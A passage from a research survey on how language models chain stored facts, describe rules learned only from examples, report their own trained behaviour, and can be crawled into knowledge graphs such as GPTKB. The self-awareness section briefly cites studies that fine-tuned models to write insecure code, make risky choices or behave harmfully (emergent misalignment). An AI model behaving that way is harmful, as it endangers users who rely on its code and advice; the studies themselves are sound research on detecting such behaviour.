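A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, because Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts and the model may just associate them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Anthropic's 2025 circuit study found both genuine two-step circuits and shortcuts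 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by using fictional facts. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also contained 450 complete examples about other couples, with and without written steps. The models recalled the individual facts and could usually answer the new questions when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

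Models could answer immediately when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, although a model trained on a shared document may learn a direct association between Russ and Showing. Balesni and colleagues found clearer evidence of chaining when they taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on its existing knowledge for the second, such as who created that language. It immediately answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so this is nearly a third of what it could have achieved.

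### Why the second step fails

A model can fail to chain two facts because it retrieves the first after the layer where it would look up the second. For example, it might retrieve Texas at layer 20 but look up state capitals at layer 10. But facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, so this problem alone would predict roughly 50% accuracy, not chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed. They also trained a model to form the bridge entity at layer 10, but it failed too because it didn't learn to do so for new questions.

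They suspect that the model represents the bridge entity in a form suited to producing its name rather than looking up another fact. This resembles Wang and Sun's explanation for the reversal curse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found direct evidence for such a mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-step chains.

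| First fact | Second fact | New chains |
|---|---|---|
| Used in chains | Used in chains | Succeed |
| Seen only alone | Used in chains | Succeed later in training |
| Used in chains | Seen only alone | Fail |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Fail |

Whether the network can chain two facts depends only on how it saw the second fact in training. By layer 5, it had correctly represented the bridge entity, which links the two facts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that state with the state for the same entity from another fact, the answer usually stayed the same, so later layers could use a shared representation. But when the network answered a question about a single fact, it already had the answer by layer 5, and an almost linear map then produced the output. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up a fact that the network had seen only alone. Training these layers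 further on facts presented as hidden states improved the failing cases. Running the same four layers twice also worked, because the second pass could use the lookup learned in the first.

This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine one invented fact with one real one. Ordinary text often refers to a programming language or a country indirectly before stating something about it, so training may already have taught the model to use the real fact as a second step. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

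Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with English biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained GPT-2-sized models on single facts about everyone, but included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some people. With the best of nine mixtures of training text, the models correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in that group who were left out of the fine-tuning data. For people without combined facts in the training text, accuracy was 1 to 2% under every mixture, even when the models recalled 97% of the single facts. Three-step questions failed for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

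In larger pretrained models, the steps don't always follow a strict sequence. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put hidden states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into another prompt and checked which entities the model then named. For two-step questions, the entities became readable in the expected order. But for four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls several likely answers early and selects among them later. The model may not use an answer just because it is readable, and on real facts, early recall could also be a shortcut. Even so, the model can sometimes answer correctly when the bridge entity appears late.

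Newer models do much better than these small ones. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The later Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

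Size and training still seem to matter even when the model doesn't need to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked about one of the resulting years. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

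### Consequences and negations

A model that fails on inverses or chains is inconsistent, because it accepts a claim but not what follows from it. For example, the models in Karmim and colleagues' study could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday when asked for each separately, but could not answer when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

One cause could be that the model hasn't learned the rule. Zhu and colleagues tested this by continuing the training of GPT-2 small on made-up families and then giving it new ones in the prompt. Given that A is the father of B, the model had to complete a sentence about whose father or son someone was. Its accuracy on inverse relations was 6% before the extra training, 38% after 30,000 families and 99% after 50,000. A harder rule, that a father's father is a grandfather, needed more examples. A model trained from scratch scored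 near zero on it after 50,000 families and 48% after 100,000. Since these prompts name only a few people, simple matching may explain some of the correct answers.

Models that learned the rule couldn't always apply it to stored facts. As the number of training families grew, Zhu and colleagues' models got better at inferring relations in new families described in the prompt but worse at inferring them in families they had memorised, where their accuracy fell below 5% at 200,000 families. Deeper models did better, so the smaller ones probably lacked the capacity to store the names.

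To handle negation consistently, a model should assign probabilities to a claim and its negation that add up to one. If it gives 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.4 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", the total is 1.3, so at least one of the probabilities is too high. The experiments on inverses and chains don't measure this consistency because they only test whether a model can produce a missing answer. The function vectors for finding negating words don't show it either, because they concern the structure of a sentence rather than stored facts.

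The way transformers store facts doesn't guarantee that they reject contradictions. If a sentence names Australia first, a left-to-right model can retrieve Canberra before it reaches the word "not", so it has to apply the negation at later tokens. Training on a sentence that says Canberra is Australia's capital makes other cities less likely in Canberra's place, but it doesn't directly train the answer to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" A triple store has a related limitation. It lists only positive facts, so it can reject Sydney only with an added rule, such as one capital per country.

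### What written reasoning repairs

Writing out the steps solves the main problem with chains. Once the model has written that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is a token in the text, so the model can process it from the first layer and look up her birthplace as a single fact. The lookup no longer depends on the layer at which the model found the name, or on whether the upper layers can use the bridge entity's hidden state.

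Reversal is harder to repair this way, because the first step is the lookup the model can't do. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match. This would use the fact in the direction the model learned it, but would work only if the list included the right person. If the model can first write down the original fact, it can easily reverse it, as the experiments with facts in the prompt show.

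Written reasoning doesn't change the weights, so the model will have the same difficulty the next time it has to answer immediately. Training on written steps doesn't necessarily fix this. Balesni and colleagues included 450 worked examples in the training data, but the models still couldn't chain new facts without writing out the steps. When Karmim and colleagues trained models on combined facts that always named the friend, accuracy on immediate two-step questions stayed at 2%, even for the people in those texts. It rose to 54% when the training text left out the friend's name, as the questions did.

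## Can a model put into words a function it learned only from examples?

Suppose a model's training text gives a function a meaningless name and lists thousands of its results, but never says what the function does. If the model can later state the rule with no examples in the prompt, it must have combined information from many separate documents. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines as reaching a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. Inferring a rule from many instances is the inductive kind, while combining two stored facts about a person, which models often fail to do, is the deductive kind.

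*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested inductive out-of-context reasoning by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. Each training document gave only a little information about something hidden, and the test questions took a different form from the training text.

| Task | Example of training data | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | A function with a random name turns 19 into 6 | What is the function's definition? |
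| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which city is it? |
| Coins | One flip of a coin called KLS lands heads | Is KLS more likely to land heads? |
| Mixture of functions | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which functions could have been in use? |
| Parity | The sum of several hidden values is odd | What is the value of one of them? |

### Nineteen functions with random names

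The functions task used 19 simple rules for whole numbers, such as x + 14, x mod 2, and division by 3 with rounding down. In one training example, a short Python program applies a function called "kwoats" to −75, and the correct output is −19. The function divides by 4 and rounds down, but this example alone would also fit adding 56. The model trained only on producing outputs, so it never practised writing a definition.

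About half of the 96,000 training examples were plain input-output pairs. The others used eight of the functions in combinations, for example by applying one to the output of another. The remaining 11 functions appeared only in plain pairs.

In the main test, Treutlein and colleagues asked the model to define a function in Python and ran its code to check the answer. A model might often write "x + 14" regardless of the function, so they also measured how often it gave each definition when asked about the other functions. For a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions, this baseline averages 1/19, or about 5%.

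GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but had difficulty with rules that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. (The researchers did not train GPT-4 on this task because of the cost.) Results also varied widely between similar functions. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had identified the kind of operation but not the number.

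The model could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, although training had shown only the forward direction. This is compatible with the reversal curse, because GPT-3.5 had already learned in earlier training that subtraction undoes addition, but had learned nothing similar that would help it reverse a fact about an invented person. Combining functions was harder. For functions seen only in plain pairs, accuracy exceeded the baseline by 6% on compositions and 20% on sums and differences.

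The model might have succeeded because its earlier training contained many examples of these common functions. Treutlein and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less common constants, and GPT-3.5 could still define functions such as x + 883.

### Five cities with code numbers

In the locations task, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training text gave their distances and compass directions from other cities at least 2,000 km away. One distance places a city on a circle, and several distances narrow down its position. Treutlein and colleagues added random errors of up to 200 km so that the model couldn't simply match distances it had memorised.

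The model was told in its instructions that a company used the codes for cities around the world and that the model had access to the real names, so it did not have to discover that the codes stood for cities.

After 25,225 training examples, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time without a list of options. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the four other options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for guessing. The food question requires a further step, because the training text didn't mention countries or food. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 at identifying the cities and answering questions about them.

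The choice of famous cities affected the results. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

### Coins, mixtures and parity

The coin task required the models to combine many random outcomes. Even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. When asked which probability was right, every model preferred 80%, but the preference was usually stronger in models trained on the 80% coin. This difference let Treutlein and colleagues correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by coin.

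A model can associate what it learns about a function with a name such as "kwoats". In the mixture task, the functions had no names. Each training document showed three results of one of two hidden functions, without indicating that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did better than the baseline but still poorly.

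In the parity task, the model had to infer eight hidden values, each 0 or 1, from whether various sums were odd or even. For example, if A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage there came from making better use of what it had learned.

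### The same examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning by putting up to 200 training examples in its prompt and asking the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. Averaged over the test questions, it did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task, even though the examples were in view. It essentially failed on locations, coins and parity, but beat the baseline on functions and mixtures.

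Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because it used more examples, about 5,000 relevant ones for a question about a function and up to 32,000 for parity. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 helped little or not at all, so having fewer examples may not be the main reason prompting did worse. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when given examples of locations in its prompt, but still worse than fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 could rarely work out the rule even with the examples in its prompt, which makes it less likely that the fine-tuned model recalls individual examples and works out the rule when asked.

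Newer models have a related difficulty using what they learn in context. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models random walks through an unfamiliar arrangement of states, such as a line, and then a task that depended on the arrangement. Leading reasoning models did better than open-weight models but did not completely solve the task.

### One added vector

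Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated what fine-tuning changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B:

output = W·x + c·B·A·x

Here c is a constant. The second term is the vector that fine-tuning adds, which can normally point in different directions for different inputs x. Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on a single MLP layer and compared the added vectors for 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along a single line, although the adapter allowed 64 independent directions.

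They then trained a single vector v instead of LoRA, keeping all the model's weights fixed. For functions and cities, they added v only at the tokens of the code name. This worked at least as well as LoRA on the test questions, including those about the function 3x + 2.

A simplified example shows how one vector could let a model name a city. Suppose the later layers read a city's position from two numbers in its hidden state, latitude and longitude. Paris is at about (49, 2), and an unfamiliar code for it starts at (0, 0). Training on distances favours adding the vector (49, 2) to the code's position, because that gives the right distance to every other city. The layers that name a city or recall its food read the same two numbers, so they now treat the code as Paris too, and training doesn't have to teach those facts separately. If the code stood for Ankara, at (40, 33), a preference for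 famous names could easily lead the model to answer Istanbul, which is nearby at (41, 29).

Wang and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation, but some of their evidence doesn't fit a simple version of it. The obvious vector for a hidden city is the difference between the model's usual state for the city and its state for the code. The trained vectors pointed in very different directions from these differences, and retraining produced different vectors again. Applying the logit lens to a vector for Tokyo showed only unrelated word fragments. Several different vectors may have the same effect on later layers, but nobody has directly shown that these vectors reach the model's existing representation of Tokyo.

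A model's ability to describe what it learned also depends on the training method. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA on every layer, Gemma showed almost no ability to describe the functions or identify the cities. They think the larger adapter overfitted to the training examples. A model with enough trainable parameters may therefore learn to produce the right outputs without learning a concept it can name.

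In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also kept the model's weights fixed, training only the vector for a new word they gave Gemma 3 4B. After training, using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant, and checked the description by putting it in the request in place of the word.

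Across seven such words, the word itself moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, and longer descriptions moved them 83% of the way. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description moved them only 32% of the way. The model also gave "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. People wouldn't expect this synonym to work, but asking for "a lack answer" shortened the model's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

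### Describing trained behaviour

The hidden rule can also concern the model's own behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training text never described them that way. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of the earlier experiments with Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. In one, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person said a chosen word. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their trained behaviour.

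| Trained behaviour | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The smallest adapter can add vectors along only one direction, so it is not surprising that a single vector reproduces its effect. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and neither worked well for the other behaviour. The models therefore don't seem to have learned a general ability to report on themselves.

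A vector that makes a model choose risky options might also make words like "risky" more likely, whatever the question. In Wang and colleagues' model trained to make safe choices, the top words for the added vector included "cautious" and "lowering". *Interim Research Report* found in the same kind of experiment that vectors changed choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, which suggests a common mechanism. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result as partly introspective, meaning the model has some access to its own internal state. A useful check would be to ask the altered model to describe other people. If it called everyone risk-seeking, its self-description would be weak evidence of introspection.

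Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that are harder to capture in one familiar word. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each choosing one kind of thing, such as flats. Five random weights between −100 and 100 determined each character's choices:

score of an option = w₁·(feature 1) + … + w₅·(feature 5)

The training text showed which option each character chose but never gave the weights. When asked for the weights after training, GPT-4o gave numbers that had a correlation of 0.54 with those implied by its own choices. For the original model, the correlation was 0.10, so general knowledge about what people like in a flat can't explain much of the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the others to 0.74.

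More recent results are mixed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it behave harmfully, then on data that reversed the change. The harmful version rated itself as more harmful than the original and corrected versions rated themselves. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that Qwen3 models of every size tested reported their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time without help. They then trained an adapter on many models with known behaviours. With it, a 14-billion-parameter model correctly described 77.3% of behaviours left out of the adapter's training, compared with 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Models may therefore need separate training to describe the behaviours they have learned.

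Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about capable AI agents in general, and larger models showed no clear advantage. An accurate self-description can therefore come from general knowledge about AI systems. This can't explain Plunkett and colleagues' result, because the weights in their experiment were random.

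### From an observation to an earlier fact

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the explanation that fits it best. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

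After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without any replies, so the replies strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o failed the test for the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed it for all three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. A model that had been given the chatbot descriptions reached 50% after four stages, while a model without them took seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but did so less as training continued.

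Imran and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. The model might first identify the behaviour and then recall the name that goes with it, or the examples might activate the name directly because training has associated the two. They suggest, but have not tried, distinguishing these by asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model has the name of an amphibian. Direct association would not be enough to answer either question.

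### A new rule or a familiar concept?

When a model correctly defines a function, it may have learned a new rule that it can report, or training may have shifted the function's name towards a concept the model could already describe. Single vectors can succeed while the model's weights stay fixed, which favours the second explanation, since a vector can draw only on computations the model already has. The confusion of Ankara with Istanbul also fits this explanation, as does Gemma's failure to describe functions after more extensive fine-tuning.

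A model can represent a function by combining familiar concepts, even if it hasn't memorised the whole function. It is unlikely to have a separate concept for x + 883, for example, but it can combine addition with a number. Similarly, it might represent a character's random preferences as separate likes and dislikes of different strengths. The more important question is whether a model can describe a rule that is harder to build from familiar parts.

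The choice of tasks makes it hard to tell whether a model can describe an arbitrary function it learned only from examples. All 19 functions have one-line Python definitions, and most are common in ordinary code. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because the model's existing biases interfered when the cities were less prominent. High scores may overstate this ability, since training only has to lead the model to the nearest concept with a name.

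A better test would compare functions that a model predicts equally well but that differ in how familiar they are. For example, one function might add 7 to every number, while another might add 7 if the tens digit is even and subtract 4 if it is odd. Both rules are easy to state in English, but only the first is a standard operation. Researchers would first check that the model gives correct outputs for new inputs, to rule out memorisation, and then ask it to define each function. If the model can report whatever rule it has learned, it should describe both correctly, but if its descriptions depend on familiar concepts, it should describe the second as something simpler, such as adding a constant.

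## Can a model's relations be read out as a knowledge graph?

A model that can state some of what it has learned could perhaps write out all its facts as a knowledge graph, with a node for each entity and a labelled link for each relation. People could then look up everything the model has learned about Hammurabi, or compare two models fact by fact. Some AI safety researchers have proposed learning from powerful models by inspecting them instead of deploying them.

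A useful readout would have to do five things:

- Keep entities apart. The city of Munich and the film *Munich* need separate nodes, while "Munich" and "München" need only one.
- Name each relation, so that a user can tell a person's birthplace from their current home.
- Cover most of what the model knows, including facts that nobody thought to ask about.
- Produce about the same graph when someone repeats the procedure.
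- Match the information that the model uses when it answers questions.

Researchers can either ask the model for its facts or decode them from its hidden states. Asking has produced graphs with up to 100 million triples, while decoding has covered only a few dozen relations at a time.

### Crawling GPT-3 from a single name

In an early attempt, Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, built graphs by passing a body of text through models such as BERT and GPT-2. A fact in such a graph might come from the text rather than the weights. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, instead gave GPT-3 only the name of an entity, such as Alan Turing, and expanded a graph around it:

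1. Ask for other names, with a prompt such as "Alan Turing is also known as".
2. Ask which relations apply to the entity, after seven examples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers maintain. For Turing, GPT-3 lists relations such as place of birth and educated-at.
3. Ask for other wordings of each relation.
4. Ask for the objects, using all the names and wordings. Keep an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it.
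5. Use the objects as new subjects and repeat.

In step 4, the prompt contains ten examples, and half of them have the answer "Don't know". Cohen and colleagues chose the "Don't know" examples by finding questions that GPT-3 got wrong. On 20 development entities, allowing "Don't know" raised the share of correct triples from 77.5% to 82.9% but lowered the number of facts per entity from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding the alternative names and wordings then raised the share of correct triples to 88.3% and the number of facts per entity to 13.0.

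For 100 other entities, 83% of the triples were correct after one round and 82% after two. With a simpler version, without "Don't know" or rewording, 55% and 43% were correct. For 20 very famous entities, 91 to 92% of the triples from the full procedure were correct. One of the few errors in the graph around Turing was the claim that computer science is named after him.

These figures measure precision, not coverage, because there is no complete list of the facts GPT-3 stores. The graphs were also small, with about 70 facts per starting entity after two rounds. Cohen and colleagues stopped there partly because of cost and partly because errors spread when a wrong object becomes the subject of further questions.

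### A hundred million triples from GPT-4.1

GPTKB is a much larger crawl that asks for all the facts about an entity in one prompt. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4.1 for what it knows about the entity, in a format that allows only triples.
2. Have the model pick out the objects that are named entities. For the Merlion statue in Singapore, these include its designer, Lim Nang Seng, but not its height of 8.6 metres.
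3. Add the new entities to a queue, and repeat for each of them.
4. After the crawl, merge relations with similar names into the more common ones, and do the same for classes such as "film".

Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl after ten layers. The first layer contains the entities mentioned with Bush, the second contains those mentioned with the first layer's entities, and so on. The crawl took 18 days and cost $14,136. The graph has 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, and merging reduced the number of relations from 936,000 to 381,000. In an automatic check of 1,000 triples against web pages, 75.5% were true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. People who checked 100 triples rated 75% true and 14% false.

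Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that accuracy stayed about the same in every layer, although the deeper layers contained more entities that Wikidata lacks. They also examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. Of these, 32 had a real subject but a wrong object, usually one closely related to the right answer. For example, the graph had William McKinley representing Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of its 17th. Nine had subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure. The other nine had a dubious relation, often because the merging step had combined relations with different meanings.

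The graph is less consistent than it is accurate. Marriage and sibling relations are symmetric, but only 16% of the marriage triples and 23% of the sibling triples appear in both directions. The crawl might have missed the other direction, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 missing spouses. It gave the expected name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Some of the original triples were probably false, in which case there was no true reverse fact to recall. But the reversal curse would predict failures on this scale, so much of the asymmetry probably comes from the model rather than the crawl.

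Other inconsistencies come from using names to identify entities. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates under another name. More than 4,000 family triples link a fictional character to a real person. For instance, the musical *Hamilton* has a character called Eliza Hamilton, but when the crawl reached her name, the model described the historical person.

### Whether a crawl ends and can be repeated

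Hu and colleagues stopped their crawl early, so it didn't show whether a model ever runs out of things to list. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* with smaller crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 stock index. They ran GPT-4.1 mini ten times on each topic, and every run ended on its own. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and produced about 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples.

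Changing the language or the model could prevent a crawl from ending. Of ten Babylon crawls in different languages, those in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours. They kept producing variants of existing entities, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B didn't finish. Llama 4 Scout had listed 2.5 million triples, most of them made up, and Teuken kept adding syllables to the name of a king.

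The Babylon crawls that finished went about 20 layers deep. Giordano and Razniewski infer that a crawl of all topics should run for about 20 layers after reaching a topic to complete that topic. By that estimate, the ten layers of GPTKB v1.5 were too few to complete a topic as broad as Babylon.

To measure repeatability, they divided the number of entity names two runs share by the number of distinct names across both runs. Suppose one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one exact name out of four, so the overlap is 0.25, even though the two temple names refer to the same entity. On the Babylon topic, the average overlap was 0.33. When they also counted names with very similar embeddings as matches, about 58% of the entities in one run had a match in the other.

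Even with the same prompt and no random sampling, these runs didn't reliably produce the same facts. One run produced 14 triples about Hammurabi and another produced 40, including all 14. The overlap between runs was 0.51 for the entities with the most facts in Wikidata, but only 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata. Starting from a different Babylonian entity made almost no difference.

Combining runs makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that three runs had in common and compared them with those from another set of three, the share of entities with a match rose from 58% to 75%. However, this filtering favours well-known facts and removes some of the rare ones that make a crawl more informative than a fixed list of questions.

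### Telling Munich from *Munich*

Version 2.0 of GPTKB identifies each entity by a number, a name and a short description instead of only a name. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 to supply the facts and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to decide which names refer to the same thing.

Suppose the graph already contains Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria, and the model then generates a triple listing "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. GPT-5 mini receives this triple and the five existing entities with the most similar names, with their descriptions. It can choose one of them, declare the entity new, or answer that it is unsure. Here it should declare the entity new, and GPT-5.1 then describes it as a film. A second check compares this description with those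 of other entities called Munich. This check matters for names such as "Faculty of Law" that belong to hundreds of entities. When the crawl reaches the film, the prompt includes its description, so the model lists facts about the film rather than the city.

Two mentions of the same new entity could create duplicates if the system processed them at the same time. To avoid this, it processes similar names one after another until a name has become common. This is partly why the crawl took 70 days. It cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Without disambiguation, the graph would have had 2.3 million entities and listed 365 members of the eurozone. Version 2.0 lists 30, and the true number is 21.

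People checked several hundred of these decisions. The system's merges were correct 98% of the time when the two mentions had the same name and 91% of the time when the names differed. It was also right in all 100 cases where it had kept two entities with the same name separate.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that an automatic judge rated 92.8% of the new graph's triples true, compared with 75.5% for version 1.5. The new graph comes from GPT-5.1 and the older one from GPT-4.1, but the new check also gave the judge a description of the entity each triple was about. Without those descriptions, the share fell to 80%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from making the triples understandable, and it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 has more knowledge than GPT-4.1.

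*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turned the method into a public tool that can crawl many models, on any topic and in any language. Disambiguation was less reliable in this tool, which used smaller open models for it. Of 61 sampled merges, 78% were correct, and most errors combined related things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the Babylonian god Shamash. A more cautious setting made fewer wrong merges but left more duplicates. Whether a crawl ends on its own also depends on the setup. On the Babylon topic, the crawl of gpt-oss-120b reached a six-hour limit without finishing, although it had finished in about an hour in the earlier study.

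### What a graph from the inside would need

A crawl requires only a model's answers, so it works even for models whose weights are secret. Internal decoding requires the weights, but it could show what the model holds before it produces any answer. Relation matrices and lenses could supply some of the parts:

1. Run the model on an entity's name and save the hidden state at the last token after a middle layer.
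2. Decide which relations apply to the entity.
3. Apply the linear map for each of these relations.
4. Decode the full name of the object.
5. Edit the subject's state and check that the model's answers change as the map predicts.

Researchers can already do steps 1, 3 and 5 for some relations. Step 2 is harder, because someone has to choose a relation before computing its map. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks and studies of a model's internals find only what the experimenter already knows to look for. A map also returns an object for any subject. If it extracts only a broad property such as "country of X", it could turn a loose association into a false triple. An internal graph would therefore need its own way to return "Don't know".

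Storing the maps would also be a problem. Separate GPT-J matrices for 381,000 relations would need about 6.4 trillion numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as the model itself has. Rohweder and colleagues tested a more compact design on OLMo-3-7B. They kept the constant from each relation's map but replaced the matrix with the entity lens, which is the same for every relation. This version gave the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the full map, but only 7 of 22 capitals, compared with 12. If this design worked in general, each new relation would need only 4,096 numbers.

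Step 4 is difficult because the maps predict only the first token of a name, but a graph needs separate nodes for people whose names begin with the same token.

The hidden state may also represent the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the entity lens was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because of a law firm called Thommessen. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. These errors may show a real confusion inside the model, which a crawl that adds "an actor" to the prompt could hide.

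Even within one relation, more information can be read from the hidden states of some subjects than others. The entity lens predicts fairly well which relations have good linear maps, but not which facts within a relation those maps get right. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of individual answers ranged from −0.40 to 0.66 across relations, with a median of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the low values largely to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens.

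### Russia by both routes

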